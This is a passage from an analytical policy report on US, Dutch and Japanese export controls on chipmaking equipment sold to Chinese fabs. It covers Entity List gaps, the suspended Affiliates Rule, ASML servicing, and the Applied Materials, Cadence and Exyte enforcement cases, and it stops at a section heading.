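BIS can also list one company while related ones go on buying, as with the fabs around Huawei. It listed Pengxinwei two years before SwaySure and Pengxinxu, although Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, an investment company of the Shenzhen city government, owns all three.

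| Fab | Evidence of a link | Added to the Entity List | Top customer of, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pengxinwei | Shenzhen state owner; reported Huawei fab | December 2022 | ASML and Tokyo Electron |
| SwaySure | Same owner as Pengxinwei | December 2024 | All five toolmakers |
| Pengxinxu | Same owner as Pengxinwei | December 2024 | All five toolmakers |
| SiEn | Past talks with Huawei about an investment | December 2024 | All five toolmakers |

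The last column suggests that listing a company made a difference. Pengxinwei was not among the 30 largest Chinese customers of any of the three American toolmakers, but the two unlisted fabs with the same owner were among the top 30 for all three. Pengxinwei may also have been at a different stage of construction, so listing may not be the only reason.

The US government had reasons for suspicion well before BIS listed SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn in December 2024. Bloomberg reported on Pengxinwei's possible role for Huawei in October 2022, and a year later on Taiwanese companies that were helping Huawei build a network of chip plants. BIS listed the three fabs less than seven weeks after the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP sent a letter about them. BIS may already have been preparing the listings, and the letter does not prove that it could have acted much earlier.

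The evidence for Huawei's role is uneven. Huawei has invested in more than 60 companies in China's chip industry since 2019, and the committee believes Huawei also directs fabs it does not formally own. The committee cites Bloomberg's reporting and satellite images that the *Financial Times* published in 2025, but also posts from the Chinese website Baidu, including one in which a user asks whether SwaySure is related to Huawei. The published evidence on SiEn, which the committee does not place under the Shenzhen investment company, relies more heavily on press reports.

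In its December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described Chinese efforts to build "additional facilities as alternate suppliers" to existing fabs. Two of the red flags that Trade Compliance Resource Hub lists address these efforts directly. Suppliers should look more closely if a new customer's managers or leading engineers overlap with those of a listed company, or if the new customer asks for a product originally designed for a customer that is now listed.

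These warnings rely on toolmakers to notice connections that their sales staff may know better than the government does. A toolmaker that sees a red flag must inquire, but it can go ahead with the sale if the answers are satisfactory. For example, the end-use rule does not forbid a sale to a fab that hired engineers from SMIC but makes only older 28 nm chips.

### Did Lam move its sales to the newer fabs?

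Lam's figures are the strongest evidence that companies BIS had not yet listed replaced listed ones as customers. Between fiscal years 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to Chinese companies already on a US list fell by about $900 million. The House Select Committee on the CCP compares this with a rise from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion in sales to companies that were on a list by February 2025.

The comparison understates the change because the second group includes the first. The committee's dollar amounts and percentages are enough to roughly separate the two groups.

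| Lam's Chinese customers | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Already on a list when they bought | $1.3 billion (29%) | $0.4 billion (7%) |
| Put on a list later, by February 2025 | $0.4 billion (10%) | $3.3 billion (52%) |
| On no list by February 2025 | $2.7 billion (61%) | $2.6 billion (41%) |
| Total | $4.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

Lam's sales to companies that were later added to the list rose by about $2.9 billion that year. Its other sales in China hardly changed, so these companies account for all the growth in its China sales. The committee thinks Lam may have redirected sales to fabs "stepping in to fill the same role" as the listed ones.

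Tokyo Electron is a rough comparison because it did not need a US license for most of its sales and so had little reason to avoid listed fabs. Companies that were listed later rose from about 23 percent of its Chinese revenue in 2023 to 30 percent in 2024, so these newer fabs were evidently buying more from it too. But their share rose by 42 percentage points at Lam, compared with 7 at Tokyo Electron, and a general construction boom is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

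Even so, some of the $2.9 billion may not be substitution. The Pentagon added CXMT to its list in January 2025, so any sales Lam made to CXMT in 2024 fall in the "later" group, although CXMT was an established company, not a replacement for a listed one. A new fab may also order most of its machines in one year and few in the next, which would produce a jump in Lam's sales even if every listed company had kept buying.

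A new customer for Lam does not necessarily replace a listed fab's production. If Lam sold less to YMTC, a flash memory maker, and more to a company that makes logic chips, its revenue could recover without anyone making up for the lost flash memory. Proving substitution would require sales by customer and evidence that the newer fabs made the same kinds of chip as the listed ones or supplied the same buyers. The committee did not publish sales by customer, so the figures support only the narrower conclusion that listing some fabs did little to reduce Lam's total business with companies the US government would soon consider a concern.

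An earlier listing would have stopped these sales, at least by American toolmakers, whereas more export enforcement agents would have made no difference because the sales needed no license. BIS needs analysts to identify such companies quickly, so having too few of them may have delayed the listing.

### The Affiliates Rule

BIS tried to make the Entity List less dependent on finding every related company with the Affiliates Rule of September 2025. The rule extends a listed company's restrictions down a chain of ownership, as long as each company owns at least 50 percent of the next.

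If a listed fab owns 60 percent of Company B, which owns 50 percent of Company C, the Affiliates Rule applies the fab's restrictions to both companies, even though the fab's indirect share of C is only 30 percent. If C owns 49 percent of Company D and no other listed party has a stake in D, the rule doesn't cover D. Without the rule, BIS has to name B and C before the Entity List covers them.

The rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it under the trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but four days earlier BIS filed a notice extending it into January 2027. The notice gives no reason for the extension and says BIS will consider public comments on the rule in later rulemaking.

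DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the truce, and China's response supports that reading. On November 9, China's commerce ministry extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities for two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The ministry said it was carrying out an agreement from the two governments' eighth round of trade talks.

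The suspension is fairly clear evidence that political choices can weaken the controls regardless of BIS's resources. BIS had written the rule and put it into effect, but the suspension removed the license requirement, leaving investigators nothing to enforce. The requirement will return after January 10 unless BIS extends the suspension again or changes the rule.

### What the Affiliates Rule would miss

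The rule would not have covered the main examples of related fabs even if it had been in force. It extends restrictions from a listed company to its subsidiaries, but not to other companies with the same owner. When BIS listed Pengxinwei in 2022, a rule of this kind would not have restricted SwaySure or Pengxinxu, because Pengxinwei did not own them. To restrict all three this way, BIS would have had to list their shared owner, the Shenzhen investment company.

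CXMT's place on the Pentagon's list does not trigger the Affiliates Rule, and adding CXMT alone to the Entity List would not cover Changxin Jidian. Listing their common owner, Changxin Technology Group, could cover both if the group owns at least half of each. Listing a city government's investment company would be a larger step because it might also restrict businesses that have nothing to do with chips.

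A fixed threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. A listed fab that owns 49 percent of another company may have nearly as much influence as one that owns 51 percent, particularly if the other shareholders are small. Ownership can also change. Huawei sold its phone business Honor in 2020 to free it from the restrictions on Huawei. The House Select Committee on the CCP reports that Shenzhen's state asset agency now holds a large stake in Honor, potentially just short of 50 percent. The agency is not a listed chipmaker, so the case shows only how a business can leave a restricted group and still have a powerful shareholder.

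The committee notes that Chinese companies can work together effectively without official corporate links. A listed fab and an unlisted one might share engineers, designs or a major customer, and none of those ties would count toward the 50 percent threshold. Suppliers would still have to rely on the red flags and the end-use rule.

The committee proposed automatically covering every subsidiary or affiliate of a listed Chinese fab, with an ownership threshold below 50 percent, and those of unlisted fabs that fall under the advanced-node rule. This would cover CXMT's affiliates before BIS listed CXMT. Toolmakers would also have to investigate minority shareholdings across a Chinese industry in which state investors often hold stakes in many companies, and they would probably stop some harmless sales rather than risk a violation. Separately, the committee worried that under the existing rule,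 BIS might begin to demand stronger evidence before listing a company if each listing automatically restricted all of its subsidiaries.

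## Why can Dutch and Japanese toolmakers sell what American ones cannot?

ASML and Tokyo Electron can sell to fabs on the Entity List mainly because BIS has exempted most shipments from the Netherlands and Japan. BIS claims the power to control almost any modern chipmaking machine made anywhere, but it lets 33 countries apply their own rules. The Dutch and Japanese governments keep the most advanced machines out of China much as the United States does. They are less strict about who can buy everything else, and they allow their companies to continue servicing machines already in Chinese fabs.

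### When US law reaches a machine made abroad

BIS can claim authority over a foreign-made machine under the EAR if controlled American parts and software exceed a "de minimis" share of the machine's value, which is 25 percent for most goods going to China. A toolmaker can often stay below that limit by buying more of its parts outside the United States.

The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) is harder to avoid because it concerns the technology used to make the machine. In the versions that the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote for chipmaking equipment in December 2024, a foreign machine can qualify in any of three ways:

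- It is the "direct product" of specified American technology or software.
- It comes from a plant whose main equipment is a direct product of American technology or software.
- It contains a part, such as a chip, that came from a plant of that kind.

The third test covers the most machines. BIS studied supply chains and found American tools so common in chip plants that it presumes every chip has passed through at least one. It therefore tells exporters to treat a single chip inside a machine as a red flag that the machine meets the test. BIS also set the de minimis share to zero for the same equipment if it contains an American-made chip, so using fewer American parts no longer helps a toolmaker unless it removes all of those chips.

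BIS applied these tests in two rules, which differ in the machines and customers they cover.

| | Equipment rule | Footnote 5 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | Specified chokepoint tools | Most other chipmaking equipment, including node-agnostic and ordinary tools |
| When it applies | The machine is going to China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo | A company with Footnote 5 in its Entity List entry is involved in the deal |

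Of the sixteen entries that received Footnote 5, nine were new to the Entity List and seven were already on it, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce significantly expands controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items* (2024).

### The exemption for 33 countries

BIS said it needed the new rules because Chinese companies of concern had kept buying foreign-made equipment that relied on American technology. But it exempted the home countries of ASML and Tokyo Electron, the two largest foreign sellers of that equipment. BIS justified the exemption by noting that the 33 exempted governments belong to multilateral export control groups, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, and have the legal authority to control the important machines themselves.

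BIS does not fully use that authority. It exempts 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, from the equipment rule without requiring them to adopt equivalent controls, a condition it sets for exempting other countries. A Dutch or Japanese company can therefore ship a machine from home without a US license under these rules even if its own government does not restrict the sale.

The exemption depends on where a shipment starts and where the seller has its headquarters. Suppose Tokyo Electron sells SMIC a node-agnostic etcher, one of the tools BIS classifies under 3B993. Tokyo Electron needs no US license to ship it from Japan, but would need one to ship it from Malaysia, which is not among the 33 exempt countries. Tokyo Electron could ship an ordinary etcher from Malaysia without a license, but an American company's Malaysian subsidiary could not. The House Select Committee on the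 CCP names Malaysia, South Korea and Israel as production hubs that the new rules reach.

The Footnote 5 rule also covers some transfers inside China. A Dutch company's Chinese subsidiary needs a US license to transfer a node-agnostic machine from its stock to a Footnote 5 fab. It doesn't need one to move a machine from a warehouse to the fab if the fab was already the intended customer when the machine arrived.

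The Select Committee argues that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could legally apply the foreign direct product rule to any foreign-made chipmaking tool, since all of them contain chips made with American technology. If that is right, the gap between American and allied sales is partly the result of a US decision. BIS wrote the exemption that covers Dutch and Japanese tools into its own regulations and could remove it, although that would mean overriding both governments.

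### What the Netherlands and Japan control instead

The Netherlands has required licenses for exports of certain advanced chipmaking equipment since September 1, 2023. The government announced the plan in a letter to the lower house of parliament, saying it would cover very specific technologies in which the country had a unique and leading position, such as the most advanced DUV immersion lithography and deposition. Japan began licensing 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. Neither country's rules name China as the target.

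The Dutch extended their licensing to some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. That November, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) amended the regulation again and repealed a separate set of national controls on dual-use goods.

Dutch and Japanese controls on the most advanced tools resemble the American ones and apply to all of China. The three countries' controls differ much more for fabs that the United States has singled out. The Dutch and Japanese governments restrict certain tools for particular customers, but the Select Committee found that no ally had restricted all tools and services for those fabs, as the United States largely does. The table shows how the rules apply to a plant where SMIC makes advanced chips.

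| What SMIC wants | From an American toolmaker | From ASML or Tokyo Electron, shipping from home |
|---|---|---|
| A chokepoint tool | US license | Dutch or Japanese license |
| A node-agnostic tool | US license | Dutch or Japanese license for specified tools only |
| Ordinary equipment and parts | US license | Usually no license, though the Dutch license some parts |
| Servicing of installed machines | US license | Generally allowed |

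The last three rows matter most for Tokyo Electron, which competes directly with the American toolmakers. ASML does not compete with them, at least in lithography, so the looser Dutch rules take few scanner orders away from American companies, but they do let listed fabs buy scanners.

### Which ASML machines can go to China

ASML has never been able to sell EUV scanners to China. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) dates the block to 2019, when the first Trump administration pressed the Dutch government to impose it. But Chinese fabs kept buying ASML's best DUV immersion machines for several years after that.

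| ASML scanner | Chips it can help make | Access for Chinese fabs |
|---|---|---|
| EUV models | Most advanced generations | Blocked since 2019 |
| NXT:2000i, NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i | Down to 5 nm and sometimes 3 nm, probably at low yields | Dutch license required from September 2023; sales stopped across China in late 2023 |
| NXT:1970i (now retired) and NXT:1980i | Down to 7 nm, less efficiently | License required only for certain advanced fabs |

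ASML could still ship its newer immersion scanners under license after the Dutch rule of September 2023, so sales did not stop at once. Late that year the Dutch government partly revoked a license for shipping two models to China.

The United States restricted the NXT:1980i before the Netherlands did. In October 2023, BIS extended the EAR to scanners of this class with any amount of American content if they were going to a plant that made advanced logic chips. ASML then needed a license to ship them to such plants, and the Select Committee gives SMIC South, which has 7 nm lines, as an example. BIS did not apply the rule to most other Chinese fabs because the same machine is suited to 28 nm chips, which the agency did not intend to restrict.

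BIS's license requirement did not apply where the exporting country had its own controls on the machine. The Dutch government introduced a license requirement for the older immersion models in September 2024, so ASML now applies to The Hague for licenses to export them. Bits&Chips' *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* notes that the Dutch requirement still applies only to certain Chinese companies, leaving ASML free to supply part of the market.

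Chinese fabs used that freedom to nearly triple their orders for the NXT:1980i between 2023 and 2024, and China's share of the lithography machines ASML sold rose quickly.

| China's share of ASML's unit sales | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry lithography | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

The percentages are shares of machines sold, so they overstate China's importance to ASML's business. China bought 59 percent of ASML's lithography machines in 2024 but provided only 36 percent of its revenue, because EUV scanners cost far more and all went elsewhere. China's share can also rise when other customers buy less, so its immersion purchases did not necessarily grow in proportion to the rise from 26 to 70 percent. The near tripling of NXT:1980i orders is stronger evidence that fabs shifted to the best machine they could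 still get.

The growth in dry lithography fits a broader expansion of Chinese chipmaking, since fabs use dry scanners for less demanding layers and older chips. Chinese fabs also have a large stock of more capable machines. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) cites an estimate of 350 advanced lithography tools operating in China. The writer is pseudonymous and the figure is rough, but it suggests how many machines a ban on new sales would leave in place.

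### The dispute over the NXT:1965i

In April 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, warned that ASML was about to sell China another immersion scanner, the NXT:1965i. The committee's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026) describes his letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, which relied on reports that shipments would begin by the end of the year. Moolenaar believed ASML was reviving a discontinued model to get around the controls.

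The dispute concerns the technical limits on the restricted machines. BIS defines the class that includes the NXT:1980i partly by overlay, a measure of how accurately a scanner lines up one layer of a chip with the layer below. The definition sets a maximum overlay error, so it excludes scanners that are slightly less accurate. BIS could extend the class to machines like the NXT:1965i by removing that maximum.

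ASML describes the NXT:1965Ci as suitable for volume production at nodes below 20 nm. Moolenaar treated this as proof that the machine was meant for advanced chips. The description fits his claim, since 16 and 14 nm chips count as advanced under US rules, but it doesn't show which Chinese fabs would buy the scanner or what they would make. The NXT:1980i has the same ambiguity, and both governments restricted it only for certain customers.

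Moolenaar asked for the NXT:1965i to be "treated no more permissively" than the NXT:1980i at any Chinese fab. That would keep the restricted plants from substituting the older 1965i. ASML could still sell both machines to many other Chinese customers, which is the larger gap.

### The claim that an EUV machine reached China

A much more serious accusation followed in June 2026, when Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV scanner might be operating in China, according to a Bloomberg report that Gore-Langton summarizes. Anonymous US officials also accused ASML of exporting EUV-related equipment and suggested it was not acting in good faith.

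ASML denied both claims. It said it had "never shipped an EUV machine to China", nor any part specially designed for one. It also argued that nobody could secretly move and run such a machine, which is about the size of a school bus, weighs roughly 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing.

The US government has published no evidence for the accusation. The officials told Bloomberg that their information was too sensitive to share, and the Commerce Department did not answer questions about whether it had proof. Officials at the Dutch foreign ministry called the claims rumors in a July memo, *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026).

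ASML's argument is persuasive for a complete, working scanner, because ASML builds few of them, knows its customers, and would probably notice if a customer stopped asking for parts. The argument is weaker for components or designs, which are easier to move. In 2018, a US court found that a competitor set up by former ASML staff had stolen ASML's secrets. That case makes a technology leak plausible, but it is not evidence that an EUV machine reached China.

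### Servicing is a separate gap

American companies need a BIS license to service machines at restricted fabs that make advanced chips. Dutch and Japanese companies can generally do this work without one, even on machines their governments would no longer let them sell. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, calls this a major gap in the controls and reports that servicing can provide as much as a quarter of a toolmaker's income.

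US restrictions on servicing apply even where BIS has made selling easier. The license exception for Wuhan Xinxin, for example, does not let American suppliers maintain or repair the chokepoint and node-agnostic machines already installed there.

ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at customers' fabs full time to maintain the machines. Without this work, a scanner gradually aligns a chip's layers less accurately, and the fab produces more defective chips. Downtime also reduces output. According to ChinaTalk, some experts think advanced tools would stop working within a year if the foreign toolmakers withdrew.

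That may be too pessimistic about the labor. Most of the field engineers are local hires or work for Chinese subcontractors, and many could keep doing the same job for the fabs at higher pay. The specialists ASML sometimes sends from abroad for difficult repairs would be harder to replace.

Parts are a bigger problem. For example, the excimer laser that produces a DUV scanner's light wears out, and the machine cannot print anything until someone replaces it. The usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and the Japanese company Gigaphoton. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might provide a substitute, and unauthorized vendors already sell copies of other parts. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies could eventually replace many foreign etching and deposition tools, though perhaps with slower machines. They are much further behind in lithography, so losing ASML's support would do the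 most damage.

ASML has built up its ability to do this work in China, and is significantly upgrading its repair center in Beijing, according to press reports cited by the Select Committee. The committee also notes that BIS did not approve ASML's license applications involving SwaySure and SiEn, but ASML could still supply those fabs with most items from the Netherlands without a US license. US officials say SwaySure has received technological support from ASML, according to TechSpot, which adds that the administration has the power to stop such relationships but has not used it.

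The United States has been asking the Netherlands to restrict servicing since at least April 2024, when Fortune reported the request (Lim, 2024). That autumn, members of the Dutch parliament asked Klever, then the trade minister, whether the government planned to let licenses lapse for spare parts used in ASML machines that Chinese companies had already bought (Klever, 2024). The question shows that the government already had some control over repairs, since it could refuse to license a part even if it didn't restrict the engineer who installed it.

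The Dutch and Japanese governments may restrict more than their published rules show. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that both countries have taken significant and often discreet steps to limit sales and servicing at advanced Chinese fabs. They kept quiet partly to avoid Chinese retaliation. Outsiders cannot easily check these steps, but the steps could explain part of the fall in ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies in early 2025.

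### Why the Dutch and Japanese governments license differently

The Dutch government describes its approach as "surgical". In answers to parliament in May 2026, the trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), said that the government shared its partners' worries about uncontrolled exports of advanced chipmaking technology and aimed to prevent undesirable end uses. But the government works under the European Union's regulation on dual-use goods, which Sjoerdsma said requires policy to be neutral between countries. Officials judge every application on its merits instead of banning exports outright. A US-style presumption of denial for one country would fit poorly with these principles.

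The neutrality of the Dutch controls is more convincing as a description of the law than of its purpose. In an earlier answer recorded by the Tweede Kamer, the government said it had introduced its licensing independently and had not aimed it specifically at China. Yet the 2023 controls followed an agreement with Washington and Tokyo, and the license the government partly revoked that year covered machines going to China. Dutch officials can weigh each application separately and still be worried mainly about Chinese fabs.

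Dutch policy also gives suppliers less responsibility for judging their customers. ASML (2025) told the Dutch news program *Nieuwsuur* that governments decide which customers may receive critical products, and that suppliers cannot assess whether a Chinese chipmaker falls under export controls. BIS expects American toolmakers to make that judgment about unlisted fabs. A government with access to intelligence can judge this better, but the Dutch system helps only if the machine needs a license.

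Dutch and Japanese caution seems to reflect a preference for acting through multilateral groups, and the difficult political and legislative work at home that going further alone would take. In further answers that June, Sjoerdsma (2026) said that multilateral groups help countries judge exports by similar standards and give companies a level playing field. CSIS gives a legal reason, stating that neither country can impose unilateral controls on goods that the Wassenaar Arrangement does not cover. That seems too strong, since the Dutch government described its 2023 measures as additional national controls.

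Commercial interests and fear of Chinese retaliation both give the Netherlands and Japan reason not to match US controls. ASML and Tokyo Electron are among their countries' most important technology companies, and both countries' manufacturers depend on Chinese supplies. CSIS attributes the Dutch government's 2025 intervention at Nexperia, a maker of older chips, partly to US pressure connected with the Affiliates Rule. China retaliated, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda plants in Mexico. China has since issued a decree that allows countermeasures against foreign organizations that help enforce another country's extraterritorial laws. A Dutch company that obeyed an American ban could therefore face penalties in China.

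Japan has explained its reasons less publicly. CSIS groups Japan's reasons with the Dutch ones and adds that President Trump's recent remarks about Japan have made closer cooperation harder to defend there. Japan also has a commercial reason for caution. If Japan matched the American restrictions, Tokyo Electron would lose sales that it can now win while American competitors wait for licenses.

TechSpot reported in June 2026 that US talks with the Netherlands and Japan on tighter rules had not produced a decisive outcome. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would impose US restrictions if the allies did not adopt their own. Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament on November 26 that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

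## What happened when a toolmaker was caught?

In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252.5 million for sending machines to SMIC without licenses. The company had moved the last stages of production to South Korea, mistakenly believing that this took the machines outside US export rules. BIS imposed the largest fine the law allowed, but only nearly five years after the first machine shipped, and it let Applied keep exporting.

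### How Applied moved the work to South Korea

The machines were ion implanters, which Applied makes at a plant in Gloucester, Massachusetts. Until September 2020, it shipped each one to SMIC as a set of modules. Engineers then installed the modules in SMIC's fab with an outer enclosure and a factory interface that came from Singapore. Applied needed no license for these sales. Between 2016 and 2020, SMIC bought 180 machines of various kinds from Applied for about $1.4 billion.

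According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), the company's trade compliance staff began discussing a "dual-build" process in spring 2020, because they thought the government might soon restrict SMIC as a military end user. Applied made its last direct shipment without a license on September 21. Four days later, it received the is-informed letter requiring licenses for SMIC. The next day, a manager told employees they needed to "go into hyper drive" on South Korea.

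Under the dual-build process, the Gloucester plant began building an implanter once SMIC had ordered it. Applied then sent the unfinished modules to its Korean subsidiary, along with the parts needed to complete them. The subsidiary, which had mainly refurbished used implanters, finished and tested the modules with help from a local contractor and shipped them to China. One type of module sat in storage in Korea unmodified. Applied set up this process only for SMIC and kept supplying other customers from Gloucester.

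Applied was also asking BIS for licenses to ship the same kind of equipment directly. After BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, its policy was to review applications for ordinary tools like these case by case, so it might have approved some. But Applied worried that SMIC would not wait. "SMIC has several of our competitors knocking on their door," a manager wrote in January 2021. The company estimated that losing the implanter business would cost it $112 million to $150 million a year in revenue, and losing all of SMIC's business more than $1 billion. SMIC's executives were also pressing for delivery, because the wait for implanters was delaying the expansion of one of its Beijing fabs.

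BIS counted 56 violations between November 2020 and July 2022. Two were attempted shipments worth an estimated $7.8 million in total. The other 54 were completed shipments worth $118.5 million. Of these, 29 went to the Beijing company that was waiting for implanters. Another eight, worth about $19.5 million, went to SMIC's South China company, which the House Select Committee says has 7 nm lines. BIS did not specify which production lines received them.

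The case involved about $126 million of equipment, roughly a third of one percent of what China spent with the five toolmakers in 2024.

### Why BIS still counted the machines as American

Applied's compliance staff relied on "substantial transformation", a customs test under which a product takes on a new country of origin if work done there turns it into something substantially different. The staff concluded that the Korean work made the implanters foreign products and drew up a checklist that gave heavy weight to hours of labor. Applied's software blocked shipments to SMIC, but employees overrode the block when a machine met the checklist.

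BIS rejected the argument because substantial transformation is not part of the EAR, which cover goods of US origin wherever they go. To fill SMIC's orders, Applied had started building the implanters in the United States and had sent nearly all the remaining parts from Gloucester. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Imposes Record Penalty* notes that the only exceptions were the two pieces from Singapore and a few parts that may sometimes have reached Korea from elsewhere. BIS therefore decided that the implanters were still of US origin when they left Korea, regardless of the assembly and testing done there.

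Applied had also relied on the de minimis exemption for foreign-made products with limited American content. BIS replied that Applied had not created a foreign-made product. The Korean plant had combined parts with half-built machines, both from Gloucester. Hours of labor made no difference, because the de minimis calculation is based only on the American content.

The ruling was fairly narrow. Wiggin and Dana's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* stresses that BIS based it on the specific circumstances, including Applied's decision to create the process solely for SMIC. If Applied had built whole implanters in Korea from mostly Asian parts, it would have had a much better argument in 2021. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty* points out that BIS has since made that route harder with a foreign direct product rule that covers sales to SMIC.

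The law firm Arnold & Porter described Applied's conduct more harshly than BIS did. The firm's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) refers to "evidence of active evasion", whereas BIS repeatedly called the company's legal position a misunderstanding and charged it only with making and attempting prohibited shipments.

The evidence is mixed on whether Applied knew it was breaking the law. A company that knew would be unlikely to write a compliance checklist for what it was doing, as Applied did. But Applied's staff had begun looking for a way around possible restrictions before any were imposed, and the interpretation they chose let the company keep an important customer. Applied could also have asked BIS for an advisory opinion on the Korean process. BIS does not mention such a request in its account of the case, although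 Applied sought more than 100 licenses for SMIC between 2020 and 2022.

### The penalty

BIS can fine a company up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Applied's cheapest completed shipment was worth just over $1 million, so the second limit applied throughout. The fine of $252,500,300 was exactly double the value of the 56 completed and attempted shipments. BIS (2026) called it the second-highest penalty it had ever imposed. The fine was less than four days' revenue for Applied, which took in $25.8 billion in fiscal 2022.

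Applied must also audit its compliance with the rules for sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2026 and 2027, and send BIS the results. BIS imposed a three-year denial of export privileges but suspended it. An active denial would bar Applied from any dealings in goods that leave the United States under the EAR, which would severely damage a company that earns about 90 percent of its revenue abroad. BIS can activate the denial if Applied fails to pay the fine or complete the audits on time. A new illegal shipment would not trigger it, although BIS could punish that separately.

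BIS fined only Applied and its Korean subsidiary, and no individuals. It said that the compliance employees and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer worked for either company. Applied Materials' *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to investors, disclosed that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their inquiries without taking action, but gave no reasons. To win a criminal case, prosecutors would have had to prove that Applied broke the law willfully, which would have been difficult if they accepted that it had misunderstood the rules.

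The settlement came almost five years after the first completed shipment and more than three and a half years after the last. BIS's case number ends in 21, so the agency may have opened its file in 2021, while Applied was still shipping implanters. BIS has not explained how it learned of the shipments. The settlement does not remove the 54 machines from SMIC's fabs.

### Cadence and Exyte

BIS has also penalized Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026), David Peters, the assistant secretary in charge of export enforcement at BIS, told Congress that BIS had fined Cadence $95 million for exporting critical technology to companies on the Entity List. Cadence's overall resolution with BIS and the Justice Department came to $140 million and included a guilty plea, whereas Applied faced no criminal charge.

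Carlson (2025) argues in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* that the Cadence settlement was an escalation because BIS relied on what the company had reason to know, including its awareness of a "high probability", as well as on what it actually knew. That standard matters more for sales to unlisted fabs than the Applied case does. Applied knew it was selling to SMIC, and the dispute was about the machines. BIS could use the Cadence standard against a toolmaker that supplied an unlisted fab despite strong signs of advanced production.

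A smaller case involved the German engineering company Exyte, whose Chinese subsidiary helped build a fab for SMIC in Beijing. BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH* describes 13 violations in 2021 and 2022, in which the subsidiary arranged for Chinese distributors to supply SMIC with 884 items subject to the EAR. The items, mostly flowmeters and pressure transmitters, were worth $2.85 million in total. The subsidiary knew that SMIC would receive the parts but did not realize that a sale between two companies in China could need an American license.

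Exyte reported the violations voluntarily and paid $1.5 million, about half the value of the goods. The legal maximum was at least $5.7 million. BIS has good reason to reward companies that come forward, since it might otherwise never learn of such sales. But a fine of half the goods' value would be a weak deterrent if BIS also imposed it on companies it had to catch. A seller with a 50 percent profit margin would roughly break even, even if BIS caught it every time.

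### When would a violation pay?

Suppose a company illegally sells a machine for a price V at a profit margin m, so it earns mV. If p is the chance that BIS catches the company and imposes the maximum fine of 2V, the company's expected gain is mV − 2pV. The violation pays on average whenever p is less than m/2.

At an illustrative margin of 50 percent, a company would expect to make money on a sale if the chance of BIS catching it was below 25 percent. At a margin of 30 percent, that break-even chance falls to 15 percent.

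The Applied case suggests several adjustments. Each row of the table changes one assumption in the simple calculation, keeping the 50 percent margin.

| Assumption | Violation pays if the chance of being caught is below |
|---|---|
| Maximum fine, paid immediately | 25% |
| Company pays the fine 4.3 years later | 38% |
| Sale also protects the company's other business with the customer | 45% |
| Half of the machines would have received licenses anyway | 12.5% |
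| If caught, the company also faces a 1% chance of losing its export privileges for a year | 17% |

A delayed fine makes violations more attractive because the company has the money in the meantime. Half of Applied's completed shipments had left Korea by late October 2021, about 4.3 years before the settlement. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a fine of twice the sale price paid 4.3 years later is equivalent to an immediate fine of about 1.3 times the price.

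A company may also gain more from selling a machine than the margin on it. The third row is based on an assumed 10 percent chance that refusing to ship the implanters would have cost Applied $1 billion of other sales to SMIC for one year. That adds $50 million to the expected benefit of shipping them. The 10 percent is a guess, but Applied clearly feared losing more than the implanter orders.

However, if Applied could have expected BIS to approve about half of its license applications, as the agency did for two toolmakers supplying SMIC, breaking the rules gained it only the sales that BIS would have refused or delayed too long, but exposed it to a fine on every machine.

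Losing export privileges would be far worse for a toolmaker than any fine. If a one-year denial had wiped out Applied's overseas revenue, the lost profit at a 50 percent margin would have been about $11.6 billion. A 1 percent chance of that loss is equivalent to an extra $116 million fine. But the threat is probably less credible against a large toolmaker than a small trading company, because fabs in the United States and allied countries also depend on Applied's machines. Legal costs, reputational damage and the loss of senior staff would also lower the break-even chance, though they are harder to estimate.

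Nobody outside the companies involved knows how many illegal sales BIS misses, so these figures don't show whether current fines are high enough. The model also assumes that a company knows it is risking a fine. Applied apparently thought its shipments were legal, so a larger fine would have helped only by making it check more carefully. Clearer guidance might have helped as much. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) warns that the government has slowed its training and outreach even as penalties have risen.

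### Proposals for larger fines and a longer deadline

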